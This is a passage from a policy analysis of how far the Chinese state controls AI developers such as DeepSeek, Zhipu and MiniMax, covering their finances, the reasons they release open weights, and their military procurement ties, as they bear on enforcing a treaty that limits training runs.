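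Companies appear to comply. Wang cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan or Xi Jinping, or repeated the official line. The controls can remain in exported models. The China Media Project, a research group, found that a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 model repeated Beijing's views on China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Wang considers the export of such models a threat to free expression abroad. Companies may also have a commercial reason to export censored models, since one model for all markets is cheaper than two.

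But these powers concern release and content, and don't cap model size. Article 2 exempts companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The unannounced training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have broken none of these rules before the model's launch. China would need a new rule to implement a treaty limiting training, though the Cyberspace Administration could enforce part of the treaty by refusing to register a model whose developer could not account for its computing.

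### Party organisations inside companies

The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation wherever at least three full Party members work, including in private companies. Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities, such as time and a place to meet. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all have Party committees.

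In a state-owned company, the Party constitution gives the Party committee a leading role and the right to discuss and decide major matters. In a private company, the Party organisation's task is to carry out Party policy, "guide and supervise" the company's compliance with the law, and lead the trade union, but it has no formal right to decide what the company trains.

A Party committee can give a company a channel to officials and a way to show loyalty, and give the Party people inside who can report what the company is doing. The committee's secretary is often also a senior manager, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether he gave an instruction as secretary or as manager. There is little public evidence about what Party members do at the younger developers, so a treaty partner shouldn't infer much from the existence of a Party branch.

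Personal ties work similarly. Cheng and Lim cite Milhaupt and Zheng's finding that 95 of the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies had formal ties to the party-state. They may have been seeking protection and access, which are commercial aims, as much as taking direction.

### Legal duties to help and to ask permission

The best-known legal duty is in Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. A person who obstructs intelligence work can face up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

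Foreign governments often cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law as proof that a Chinese company must hand over whatever the state wants. Companies can point to the words "in accordance with law" in that article and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Neither side has much evidence of how agencies use the law, and the lack of public cases proves little because the law requires those who help to keep quiet. But a company that wanted to refuse would have no obvious independent court to turn to, so a request would be very hard to resist in practice.

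Article 7 concerns help with intelligence work, such as handing over a user's messages, and doesn't clearly cover an order to train a model. If officials wanted a company to run a secret training project, they would more likely rely on a contract or an informal instruction.

Other laws give the state a veto over what companies disclose. Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) forbids companies to give data stored in China to "foreign judicial or law enforcement" bodies without official approval. Fines can reach 5 million yuan, and in serious cases the company can lose its licence. It is unclear whether an inspector under an AI treaty would count as such a body, but few companies would risk opening their training records to one without asking first. An agreement with inspections would therefore need Beijing to approve them in advance. Because of the law, a company might refuse to show its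 records even if it had no violation to hide.

Export controls work similarly. In August 2020 the ministries of commerce and science added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. A company cannot lawfully sell such technology abroad without the commerce ministry's consent.

### Window guidance

Window guidance is an informal instruction from a regulator to a company, given without a published rule. The term comes from banking, where central banks told commercial banks how much to lend. The instruction may come by phone or in a meeting. In September 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market.

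No statute obliges a company to obey a regulator's informal call. But the same regulator may also decide on the company's next registration, so the consequences of refusing are uncertain and possibly serious. Companies can sometimes bargain over an informal instruction, ask for exceptions or comply slowly, which is harder with a written rule.

Beijing could use window guidance to stop a dangerous training run within days, without passing a law, which would be useful to a treaty partner. But it could also use it to order a breach of the treaty without leaving a document behind. Outsiders mostly learn of such instructions from anonymous sources in the press, who may be mistaken or have an interest in how the instructions are seen. If a company claimed that officials had told it to exceed a limit, both the claim and any denial would be hard to check.

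### How much of this is control?

Cheng and Lim describe the Chinese state as an investor with mostly small stakes, a regulator that relies heavily on local subsidies, and a customer that sets strict terms. They argue that its influence in each role is usually indirect, contrary to the common picture of an AI sector under central command. Companies control their daily business and adjust their plans to what they think officials want. Board seats and special management shares give officials a view of company strategy. China Mobile, for instance, nominates a member of iFlytek's strategy committee.

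Companies also influence the rules. In 2022, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, used his seat on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a Party-led advisory body, to ask for policies that would speed up the sale of self-driving services, in which Baidu had invested heavily. Tencent's Pony Ma submitted more than fifty proposals to the national legislature. SenseTime, iFlytek, Alibaba's cloud business and Huawei have all helped write national technical standards for AI. Cheng and Lim warn that regulators who listen too closely to such companies may end up serving them.

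There is strong evidence that companies take part in policymaking, but weaker evidence that they influence it. Cheng and Lim show that Li made proposals and that the government later supported self-driving cars, but they do not trace a particular rule to his proposals. The government might have backed self-driving cars anyway, since it had assigned that field to Baidu in 2017.

The paper says that the state owns shares in only three of the fifteen national champions, but its own table shows state stakes in five, including nearly 24 percent of the facial-recognition company Yitu. A more important weakness is that Cheng and Lim explicitly do not analyse Chinese AI law as such, and treat pre-release registration and the intelligence law as background at most. Looking mainly at subsidies, shareholdings and contracts makes a finding of persuasion more likely. Their conclusion that Chinese AI governance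 is "not necessarily autocratic" seems right about how officials encourage innovation, but much less convincing about what a chatbot may say.

Cheng and Lim's paper relies on company documents, published contracts, press reports and a few anonymous interviews. They do not claim to capture every channel of influence, and they do not measure how much each one matters. They cannot rule out informal agreements or undisclosed data-sharing, partly because only a founder and a few executives may know about contracts that involve sensitive data.

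### Police contracts and commercial software

The best quantitative evidence that serving the state can help a company's private business comes from facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether companies that worked for the police went on to produce more software for ordinary customers.

Economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and checked the list against nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 1,100 of the companies had won at least one contract. Chinese companies register new software with the industry ministry, so the economists could count each company's products. They trained a neural network to sort the products by intended customer, such as a shop or a traffic department.

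Beraja and colleagues compared companies that had all won a first contract from a police or security agency, but in different places. Some contracts came from prefectures (administrative areas around a city) with an above-median number of high-resolution surveillance cameras per resident. These contracts probably gave companies more video to train on. The researchers tested whether these companies' output grew more after the contract than that of companies with contracts in areas with fewer cameras. Comparing companies with and without police contracts would not show why the winners did better, because a contract brings money, prestige and contacts as well as data.

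Three years after the contract, companies with police contracts in camera-rich areas had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, equal to 20 percent of what they had produced before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more products for government. The commercial estimate is fairly uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it less likely that the police in camera-rich areas had simply picked faster-growing companies.

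The result held when the economists controlled for the contract's value, the tasks it required and the area's wealth. It also held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, or counted only contracts outside a company's home province, where its political connections should matter less.

Data was only part of the benefit. In the same estimates, companies with police contracts in areas with few cameras released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, which is about three quarters of the increase in the camera-rich group. The study was not designed to explain this shared increase, which may reflect money, reputation or growth that would have happened anyway.

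Cheng and Lim doubt that the companies were allowed to keep the data. Yitu's contract with a railway police bureau required it to hand over the source code of the custom-built system without keeping copies, and to return all data and delete it from its own systems. Huawei had to do much the same with its data in Sichuan. Cheng and Lim think that government money and adapting products explain the innovation better than the data does.

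This objection only partly answers the study. Two contracts are a small sample, and companies may do what a contract forbids. Engineers can also apply what they learned to their next product without copying a file. Cheng and Lim's explanation fits the 5.8 products that came with any contract, but it fits the extra 1.9 less well, since the value and tasks of the contracts don't seem to account for them. They were also explaining a rise in patents, whereas Beraja and colleagues counted registered software. The study has weaknesses too. Beraja and colleagues never observed which data a company received, but inferred it from the number of cameras. Their neural network matched the human labels for a product's customer only about 72 percent of the time.

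A follow-up study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), found that police and security agencies bought more facial-recognition systems after local protests. To check that the protests caused the purchases, it used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but has little to do with police budgets. It also found that weather that favoured protest led to less of it in places with more of these systems than in places with fewer.

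Companies that won their first contract after unusually high unrest released around 10 more software products within two years, an increase of nearly 49 percent, and some of these were for commercial customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Companies that won no contracts did not seem to suffer.

The economists cannot see officials' motives, so they use recent unrest as a stand-in. They also say they are not claiming that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. Still, this is about as clear a case of blended motives as any on record, because the police bought for control and the company sold for profit under the same contract.

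### Do the findings apply to language models?

The data findings mostly do not carry over to language-model developers, because street-camera video is of little use in training a model to write or program. DeepSeek trains on public web text and public datasets, according to Cheng and Lim, who rely on the company's own papers. Disputes over these developers' data sources often involve American companies. Wang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers on a large scale.

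Government data outside facial recognition is also harder to get. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) found that institutional and technical obstacles still hindered data-sharing between government and companies in other sectors, though some of those obstacles may have shrunk since then. Beraja and colleagues suggest the same mechanism could work with health records and satellite data, and a developer that built a medical assistant might well benefit from hospital records. But the contracts they studied end in 2019, before most of the young language-model developers existed, so nobody has tested whether the mechanism works for those companies.

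The more general finding, that a company can partly reuse work a public customer pays for, may carry over better. A language-model developer can reuse a document-search tool built for a city government, just as a camera company can reuse its tracking software. The scarce resource the state can give these developers is probably computing power rather than data, so computing vouchers could have an effect like that of the police video, though this is a guess by analogy.

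### Beijing's plans and the cities' ambitions

Central and local governments both want Chinese AI to succeed, but local governments also want it to succeed in their own areas. Local officials' careers depend partly on growth and on visible progress towards national priorities, so they compete for companies. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2020), which draws mostly on sources from 2019 and earlier, also found this competition, and credits part of China's progress in AI to regional clusters that compete for talent and capital.

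Sometimes this competition gives Beijing what it wants. Guizhou began developing cloud computing in 2011 and became a national pilot zone for big data in 2014. By 2021 it was part of a national scheme to move computing from the crowded east to the west, a policy the province had in effect tested before Beijing adopted it.

Competition between local governments can also waste money. Cheng and Lim describe how they rushed to build AI industrial parks after signals from the central government, which led to duplicated projects, half-used buildings and a shortage of skilled staff. Every mayor wanted a park, although a national planner would have preferred a few well-used sites.

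For an AI agreement, the bigger problem is enforcement, because local governments sometimes let companies try new technology before national rules are settled. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis on public roads, although no national law yet settled who was liable for accidents or how companies should handle the data. Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis in the city by 2024. That year one hit a pedestrian, and safety rules came under closer scrutiny. In 2017 the online retailer JD.com tested delivery drones across Shaanxi province with the provincial government's support. The following year, the national aviation regulator chose it to lead an official pilot project.

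Companies gain bargaining power because they can choose where to invest. They also try to build good relations with officials. In a study of 6,541 company-years cited by Cheng and Lim, Hanming Fang and colleagues found that Chinese companies spent more on entertainment and donations when a new local leader took office.

An agreement to limit training would put the city that hosts the data centre in an awkward position, because the city may have provided the land and electricity itself. Its officials could ignore violations even if Beijing sincerely wanted to keep the agreement.

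The taxi and drone cases don't prove that this would happen, because in both, national rules were missing or incomplete and the local government filled the gap. Cheng and Lim give no example of a city that let a company skip a clear national requirement, such as registering a chatbot. A training limit would probably hold better if Beijing wrote it as a national rule, had a central body do the inspections, and stopped rewarding local officials for the size of the models trained in their city.

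## What do the developers themselves want, and how do they make money?

How a company reacts when officials offer it money or withhold a licence depends on what it already wanted. Founders' speeches are some evidence of that, but founders who are raising money have reasons to sound ambitious. Financial accounts are harder to embellish, and two of the young developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, have had to publish theirs since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

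### Four business models

Alibaba releases many of its Qwen models with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and modify them. It hopes to earn the money back by renting out computers. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, so a business that builds on Qwen may well run its software in an Alibaba data centre. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba names HP and AstraZeneca among its clients, and that Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its own language model, which may bring Alibaba's cloud more customers across South-East Asia.

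Selling the models themselves was a tiny business until recently. The research firm Frost & Sullivan put the whole Chinese market for language models at 5.3 billion yuan (about $740 million) in 2024 and ranked Zhipu second, with 0.31 billion. The firm didn't name the other sellers, but the founding dates and stock listings it gave for two of them match Alibaba, with 0.30 billion, and Baidu, with 0.22 billion. Such sums hardly matter to companies that large, so Alibaba gave up little revenue by making Qwen free.

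For years Baidu favored closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Its founder, Robin Li, was among their strongest defenders in China. But in June 2025 Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

Zhipu sells its models in two ways. It installs them on clients' own machines, or it runs them on servers it controls and charges clients for each request their software sends through an application programming interface (API). Installations brought in 95.5 percent of Zhipu's revenue in 2022 and 84.5 percent in 2024.

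DeepSeek had no such need for customers, because its founder's hedge fund funded it. Still, at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of its models into their systems by March 2025, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. DeepSeek reportedly installed some itself, but the weights are free, so an agency could also hire another firm to install them without paying DeepSeek.

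DeepSeek took on outside investors only in 2026. Computing costs are the most likely reason, since they have risen steeply at the two companies that publish accounts. Liang Wenfeng doesn't seem to have changed his aims to suit the investors. In May he told them that DeepSeek was interested only in doing what made its models more intelligent, according to a source who spoke to Jiang.

### Revenue, research and losses

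Zhipu and MiniMax both grew very fast in the first half of 2026, and both spent more than twice their revenue on research. The table draws on the half-year results of MiniMax (2026) and on 虎嗅's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) for Zhipu. Zhipu's dollar figures are converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $116.6 million |
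| Growth over a year | 400% | 283% |
| Largest source of revenue | Online access to models (86.5%) | Online platform and business services (63.4%) |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | about $317 million | $296.9 million |
| Adjusted net loss | about $292 million | $293.0 million |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, mostly computing and staff. The adjusted loss leaves out items such as share awards to employees.

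Zhipu now earns far more from online access than from installations. Installations earned 128.7 million yuan, a fifth less than a year earlier, while online access earned 825 million, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*. 虎嗅 attributes the growth in online access mainly to programming tools, which send models far more text than a chatbot user does. Zhipu keeps only about 25 percent of its online access revenue, compared with the 59 percent it kept from installations in early 2025.

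Zhipu's growth hasn't paid for its research yet. Its gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan over the year, while its research spending rose by about 540 million. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) correctly reports that the net loss shrank, but this was mostly an effect of accounting. The 2025 figure included a charge of 429 million yuan for early investors' special rights, which ended when Zhipu listed. The adjusted loss grew from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion yuan.

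The most recent months look better. Zhipu's managers said that annualised revenue, calculated as August's revenue times twelve, had reached $1.6 billion by the end of that month. This implies revenue of about 900 million yuan in August alone, nearly as much as in January to June together. One month is weak evidence for a full year, and even at that rate Zhipu would earn about a fortieth of what the American developer Anthropic was earning in July.

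Zhipu's installations give the best indication of how much of this money comes from the state. The Edge Singapore reported that backing from local government funds had helped Zhipu win contracts from state-owned enterprises, which prefer their own customised systems to a public cloud. Zhipu has also built a model that monitors a city's buses and predicts when they will arrive. Installations now bring in less than a seventh of Zhipu's revenue, so if state clients bought mainly installations, their share of revenue has fallen sharply. This is only a rough inference, since private companies buy installations too and a government office can pay for online access. Zhipu also depends less on its five largest customers, which supplied 61.5 percent of revenue in 2023 and 40 percent in the first half of 2025.

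MiniMax earns most of its money abroad. It makes consumer apps such as the video generator Hailuo AI and sells online access to its models. Customers outside mainland China supplied 60.8 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from about 72 percent a year earlier, according to *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜, 2026). A treaty partner that threatened to close its market would therefore have more leverage over MiniMax than over Zhipu, at least as Zhipu's business stood in 2025, when almost nine tenths of its installation revenue came from mainland China.

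### Why both companies listed in January 2026

Zhipu went public on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax followed within days, while much larger American developers were still privately funded. In *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, Liu attributes the difference to China's smaller pool of private investors, who also press companies to show early that they can make money. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the venture firm Leonis Capital, told Liu that the Chinese start-ups were burning a lot of cash and that the stock market was the easiest place to get more.

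Before its stock market listing, Zhipu had raised more than 8.36 billion yuan in eight private rounds. In the first half of 2025 it used up 327 million yuan a month, compared with 3 million a month in 2022, and at that pace the money it had raised would have lasted about two years in total. Its early investors also held redemption rights, which could oblige Zhipu to buy back their shares. Accountants treat such rights as debts, and they were the main reason Zhipu owed 6.15 billion yuan more than it owned in the middle of 2025. The listing brought in new money and cancelled these rights, so Zhipu no longer risked having to buy back the shares.

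Zhipu could not meet the Hong Kong exchange's ordinary financial tests, so it listed under separate rules that let specialist technology companies go public before they have much revenue or any profit. The sale raised about $560 million, and Zhipu planned to spend 70 percent of the proceeds on research into general-purpose models. MiniMax raised about $620 million.

China Daily (2026) reported that the public asked for more than 1,159 times the shares on offer to them in Zhipu's sale. Zhipu's share price rose from HK$116.20 at the start to HK$2,980 in June, then fell to HK$1,195 by the end of August. In July, MiniMax raised another HK$16 billion from new shares and a bond, more than three times what its listing had brought in, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. Zhipu wants a second listing in Shanghai, where it would sell new shares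 worth between 2 and 8 percent of its capital (Wu and Singh, *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*).

DeepSeek doesn't fit this explanation well, since it raised far more in two private funding rounds than Zhipu did by listing, even excluding Liang's own contribution. Investors may simply have wanted the most famous company. Zhipu's share price also rose before DeepSeek raised most of its money, which may have persuaded some investors that Chinese AI companies could be worth a great deal.

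A stock market listing adds commercial pressure. Zhipu's first-half revenue was about 30 percent below analysts' expectations, according to Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026), and a listed company faces such comparisons twice a year. If Zhipu stopped a large training run to comply with an agreement, it would have to explain the decision to shareholders who bought the stock for its growth.

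### The price war

Chinese developers charge little, and many charge nothing. State media count more than 1,500 Chinese models. The Chinese word *neijuan*, or "involution", means working ever harder for ever smaller rewards. Thorbecke, in *China's AI Dragons Must Survive 'Involution' to Conquer the World*, applies it to AI and compares the sector with electric vehicles and food delivery, where many companies also undercut each other to gain market share. Another problem is that neither Chinese consumers nor Chinese companies pay for software, Xiao told Liu.

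Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told Thorbecke that price cuts were "part of a process" and that prices would recover as the industry matured. He also objected to foreigners attributing everything to government subsidies. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Zhipu has taken money from local governments. But the government's behaviour supports him on the price war, because officials who wanted cheap models above all else would not complain about the competition that lowers prices. Xi Jinping has asked whether every province needs to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and the planning ministry has promised to prevent "disorderly competition" in AI.

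Big platforms can use their other businesses to subsidize low prices, so they can sustain them for longer than start-ups such as Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. So far, though, the price war hasn't pushed prices below the cost of running the models. Zhipu lost a little on online access in the first half of 2025, but both it and MiniMax made a gross profit a year later. But prices don't cover the research behind the next model.

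### Customers who distrust the cloud

Many Chinese companies won't send their data to anyone else's servers. In interviews for Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*, AI founders and employees of cloud companies and public bodies repeatedly said that employers forbid staff to put private company data into cloud AI services, whether American or Chinese. A manager at a Chinese cloud company explained that people often don't enforce contracts seriously and that everyone expects data to leak.

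These companies prefer to run models on their own machines, and an open-weight model suits them because they can download it and use it offline. State-owned enterprises are even more cautious. Officials encourage them to use the cloud services of state telecom companies, which many in the industry consider technically weaker than Alibaba's.

Zhipu's independence helped it here as well. A retailer may not want to buy AI from Alibaba, which competes with it in online shopping.

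But state clients are not always worth having. One founder in Shanghai told the Sinocities interviewer that governments "never pay on time" and keep asking for more work. Alibaba helped build a traffic and city-management system for Hangzhou that became a national model, then laid off most of the staff who worked on such projects and closed the division.

In the latest figures, Zhipu's online revenue grew 28-fold in a year while its installations shrank, so distrust of the cloud does not decide everything. Perhaps customers worry less about sending program code to a server than about sending client records. Some may also have stopped paying Zhipu for an installation and put its free weights on their own machines instead. Distrust of the cloud therefore helps open models spread, but it does not necessarily help the companies that make them.

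### Why give the models away?

People offer four explanations for China's preference for open weights: developers want customers, they lack chips, they want prestige, or the state encourages them. The reason matters for an AI agreement because a company that publishes weights to win customers could stop if another way of winning them were as profitable, but if the state is behind the policy, a treaty partner would have to raise it with Beijing.

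The hope of winning customers explains well why Alibaba releases free models. It explains DeepSeek's and Zhipu's releases less well, because neither company has a large cloud of its own, and other providers can host their models and charge for them. Meinhardt and colleagues found that these companies, like open developers in the West, count on free users to buy something else later. The researchers doubt that anyone yet knows how much this will earn. Zhang Peng told Thorbecke that open source alone "is not enough to sustain a company".

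People outside China most often explain the release of open weights by chip scarcity. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, and a developer that can't serve everyone from its own data centres may be glad if customers run the model on theirs. Zhipu admits that a shortage of computing power has hurt its service at busy times. Open weights also offer some protection against sanctions. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Liu that if Washington sanctioned a company, other people could keep using products built on its open models.

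Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, used data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to look for effects of American restrictions. They counted "forks" (copies that programmers make in order to change the code) of projects related to language models. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks linked to China rose by 0.143 per project, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, while those linked to the United States rose by 0.012. The gap was widest around the export controls on advanced computing.

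This is an association, and Jin and colleagues word it as one. Other things changed in the same years, including the quality of the Chinese models that people could copy. More importantly, the study measures what programmers did with open projects, not why Alibaba or DeepSeek published their weights. It is decent evidence that restrictions raise demand for open models in China, but much weaker evidence about supply.

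Prestige is harder to measure. Researchers gain standing abroad when others use their work, and many of them believe that open science is better science. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is a small piece of evidence that the company values prestige. Almost anyone may use the model freely, but a company with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, has to credit Moonshot publicly instead of paying a fee.

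The state has encouraged openness. It praised open source in its 2017 AI plan and has recently asked universities to count open-source contributions when they assess academics. Xi called for open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. But Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the state has supported open developers mostly by creating a favourable environment, not by paying them, and that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state help. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a symposium only after DeepSeek's V3 model had made the company well known.

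Chip controls and official support for open source alone do not seem to explain why Baidu opened its models. Baidu had faced the same chip controls as other Chinese developers since 2022 and had heard the same official praise of open source since 2017, yet it kept its models closed until June 2025. It changed course five months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, which drew users around the world partly because it was free. Meinhardt and colleagues point to competitive pressure from successful open models, and the timing fits. Alibaba restricted some of its 2024 models to research and DeepSeek's V3 licence limited large-scale commercial use, but both companies dropped such limits in 2025. Zhipu's history is also evidence against chip controls as the main cause of open releases, because it published the weights of a large model in 2022, more than two years before Washington put it on a trade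 blacklist.

Competition for users seems to best explain why almost every Chinese developer now publishes its models' weights, and scarce chips and official approval made the choice easier. That approval may not last. Meinhardt and colleagues think a serious accident or a threat to national security could lead Beijing to restrict open models quickly, and Chinese policymakers are already increasingly worried about misuse.

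### Artificial general intelligence and AI Plus

Several founders say that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a computer system that matches human abilities across the board, is a bigger goal for them than market share. Liang repeated to his new investors that DeepSeek was pursuing AGI. Zhang told Thorbecke that it had been Zhipu's mission since the company started in 2019, and MiniMax also names it as a goal in its public statements.

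They are less confident about getting there first. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, said that the gap between Chinese and American models "may be widening". Justin Lin, then technical lead for Qwen, said a Chinese company had a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years, and called even that optimistic. He complained that American companies could put enormous computing power into next-generation research while his own team was stretched thin.

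A company can easily claim to be pursuing AGI, and the claim attracts both investors and engineers. Zhipu's and MiniMax's research budgets don't show whether they mean it, because better models also sell better, so a company that cared only about revenue might spend just as much. There is stronger evidence that Liang means it, since he put his own money into DeepSeek and kept nearly all the votes, which lets him ignore other investors who want revenue.

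The government emphasizes the spread of AI through the economy more than the developers do. Its AI Plus initiative sets targets for how widely people use AI devices and agents, and a hospital or factory can meet such targets with last year's model. Beijing also wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it cares about the frontier too. But a limit on the largest training runs would hurt AI adoption much less than it would hurt a founder who wants to build AGI. If China agreed to such a limit, some of the pressure to break it could come from the developers.

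Liang would then be a violator motivated by neither profit nor security. A fine might not deter him, since he has shown so little interest in revenue. But he would still need computing power, so Belfield's proposal to let only compliant companies accumulate advanced chips would probably worry him more.

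## How closely do the developers work with the military and security services?

Liang's own ambitions would matter less to a treaty partner if the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, already had a say in DeepSeek's work. Military customers could also give the more commercial developers a reason to break an agreement. The public evidence of such ties is thin, and much of it comes from the US government, which has an interest in justifying its restrictions on these companies' access to chips.

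### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, firms and talent between the civilian economy and the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007. Xi Jinping wants the army to draw on civilian technology and the state-owned defence conglomerates to face competition from outside suppliers. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but their goals seem unchanged.

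Some foreign observers see China's military-civil fusion programme as a working system. *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, counts even ordinary companies such as Alibaba and the car maker BYD among the programme's supporters. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden supports this view. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. It then sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

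Others see cooperation between private companies and the military as mostly an aspiration. According to the South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US* (2025), little came of decades of talk about letting private companies bid for defence orders, because state conglomerates dominated the sector. Beijing began pushing harder in 2016. Private companies have since become significant in procurement, but red tape, corruption and American sanctions still hinder them. Tengden's case also fits this view, since McFaul and colleagues describe its drone as one of the first complete military systems the PLA is known to have bought from a company outside the state sector.

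### What the army buys

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied who wins the PLA's AI contracts, using 2,857 award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords and had a language model judge each notice, and a person resolved disagreements between the two methods. Their broad definition of "AI-related" covered drones, virtual-reality trainers and data processing as well as language models, but left out medical systems.

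In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers examined the 338 that had won two or more and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. The nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338, or 72 percent, and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups.

Nontraditional vendors earned much less than state-owned enterprises, though. Among contracts with a published value, state-owned enterprises won $242.9 million, nontraditional vendors $100.8 million (about 26 percent) and research institutions $43.4 million. The average contract was worth about $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor and $747,000 for a state-owned enterprise. The state electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, while only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

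The vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, nearly the same as the state-owned enterprises' 63 percent. That suggests fairly open competition, but the notices list only the top three bidders, so they omit small companies that placed lower or never got permission to bid.

This market is growing but small. The PLA published 1,249 of these notices between May and December 2024, up from 1,039 in the same months of 2023. McFaul and colleagues call this a rise of 16 percent, but by their counts it is 20 percent. The published contract values for both years total $535.5 million, about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek raised in its second funding round.

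McFaul and colleagues name none of the frontier developers among the suppliers they describe. The supplier most closely connected to one is Tsinghua University, which owns 3.5 percent of Zhipu and won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Those contracts are with the university, not Zhipu, though the two share some researchers.

The companies that do sell to the army have ordinary business reasons. A public contract can lead to further work that the PLA doesn't advertise, often at higher margins than civilian work, and registered suppliers get subsidies and prestige. So even a signed military contract wouldn't show whether a developer was acting for profit or to serve the state. Similarly, Chinese facial-recognition companies sold to the police for profit, although the police wanted the technology for control.

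### What the notices leave out

The PLA does not publish its classified contracts, so the study almost certainly undercounts PLA purchases. It would miss a frontier developer doing classified work. It would also miss a developer that sold its model to a defence conglomerate, which then sold the PLA a system built with it, because the contract notice names only the conglomerate.

The ownership labels are also rough because they depend on what companies report about themselves. Moonshot AI would count as a nontraditional vendor, although government bodies indirectly hold 18.1 percent of it. iFlytek Digital counts as one too. The voice-recognition company iFlytek sold its stake in the firm in 2021, but iFlytek executives turned out to be behind the new owners.

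The study's biggest gap is that its notices end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so it can't show how far the army has adopted the models that matter most here. A later study from the same centre covers what the PLA asks for rather than who supplies it. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the requests include drone swarms, deepfake tools and systems that make decisions on their own.

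### Contracts, downloads and accusations

A developer that signs a contract with the PLA knowingly sells to the military, but a military unit can also download an open-weight model and run it without telling the developer. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military tool on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. That did not show that Meta works for the Chinese army, and a PLA unit's use of Qwen or DeepSeek is not enough to show that their developers do.

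Accusations by governments or rivals may rest on good intelligence that nobody can publish, or on very little evidence, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

In June 2025, an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that it appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the count is right, many of those records may only be requests for systems that run DeepSeek's free model, which another firm could install. The official also claimed that DeepSeek had provided services to PLA research institutions. That would be a direct link, but no contract supporting the claim has become public.

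The Department of Homeland Security has since ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, according to a US government notice of 27 October reported by the Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The notice cited supply-chain and data-security risks, which would exist even if DeepSeek had never dealt with the army, because Chinese law requires every company to assist intelligence work. The order does not apply to private companies, and Microsoft offers R1 to its cloud customers.

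### Zhipu and the Entity List

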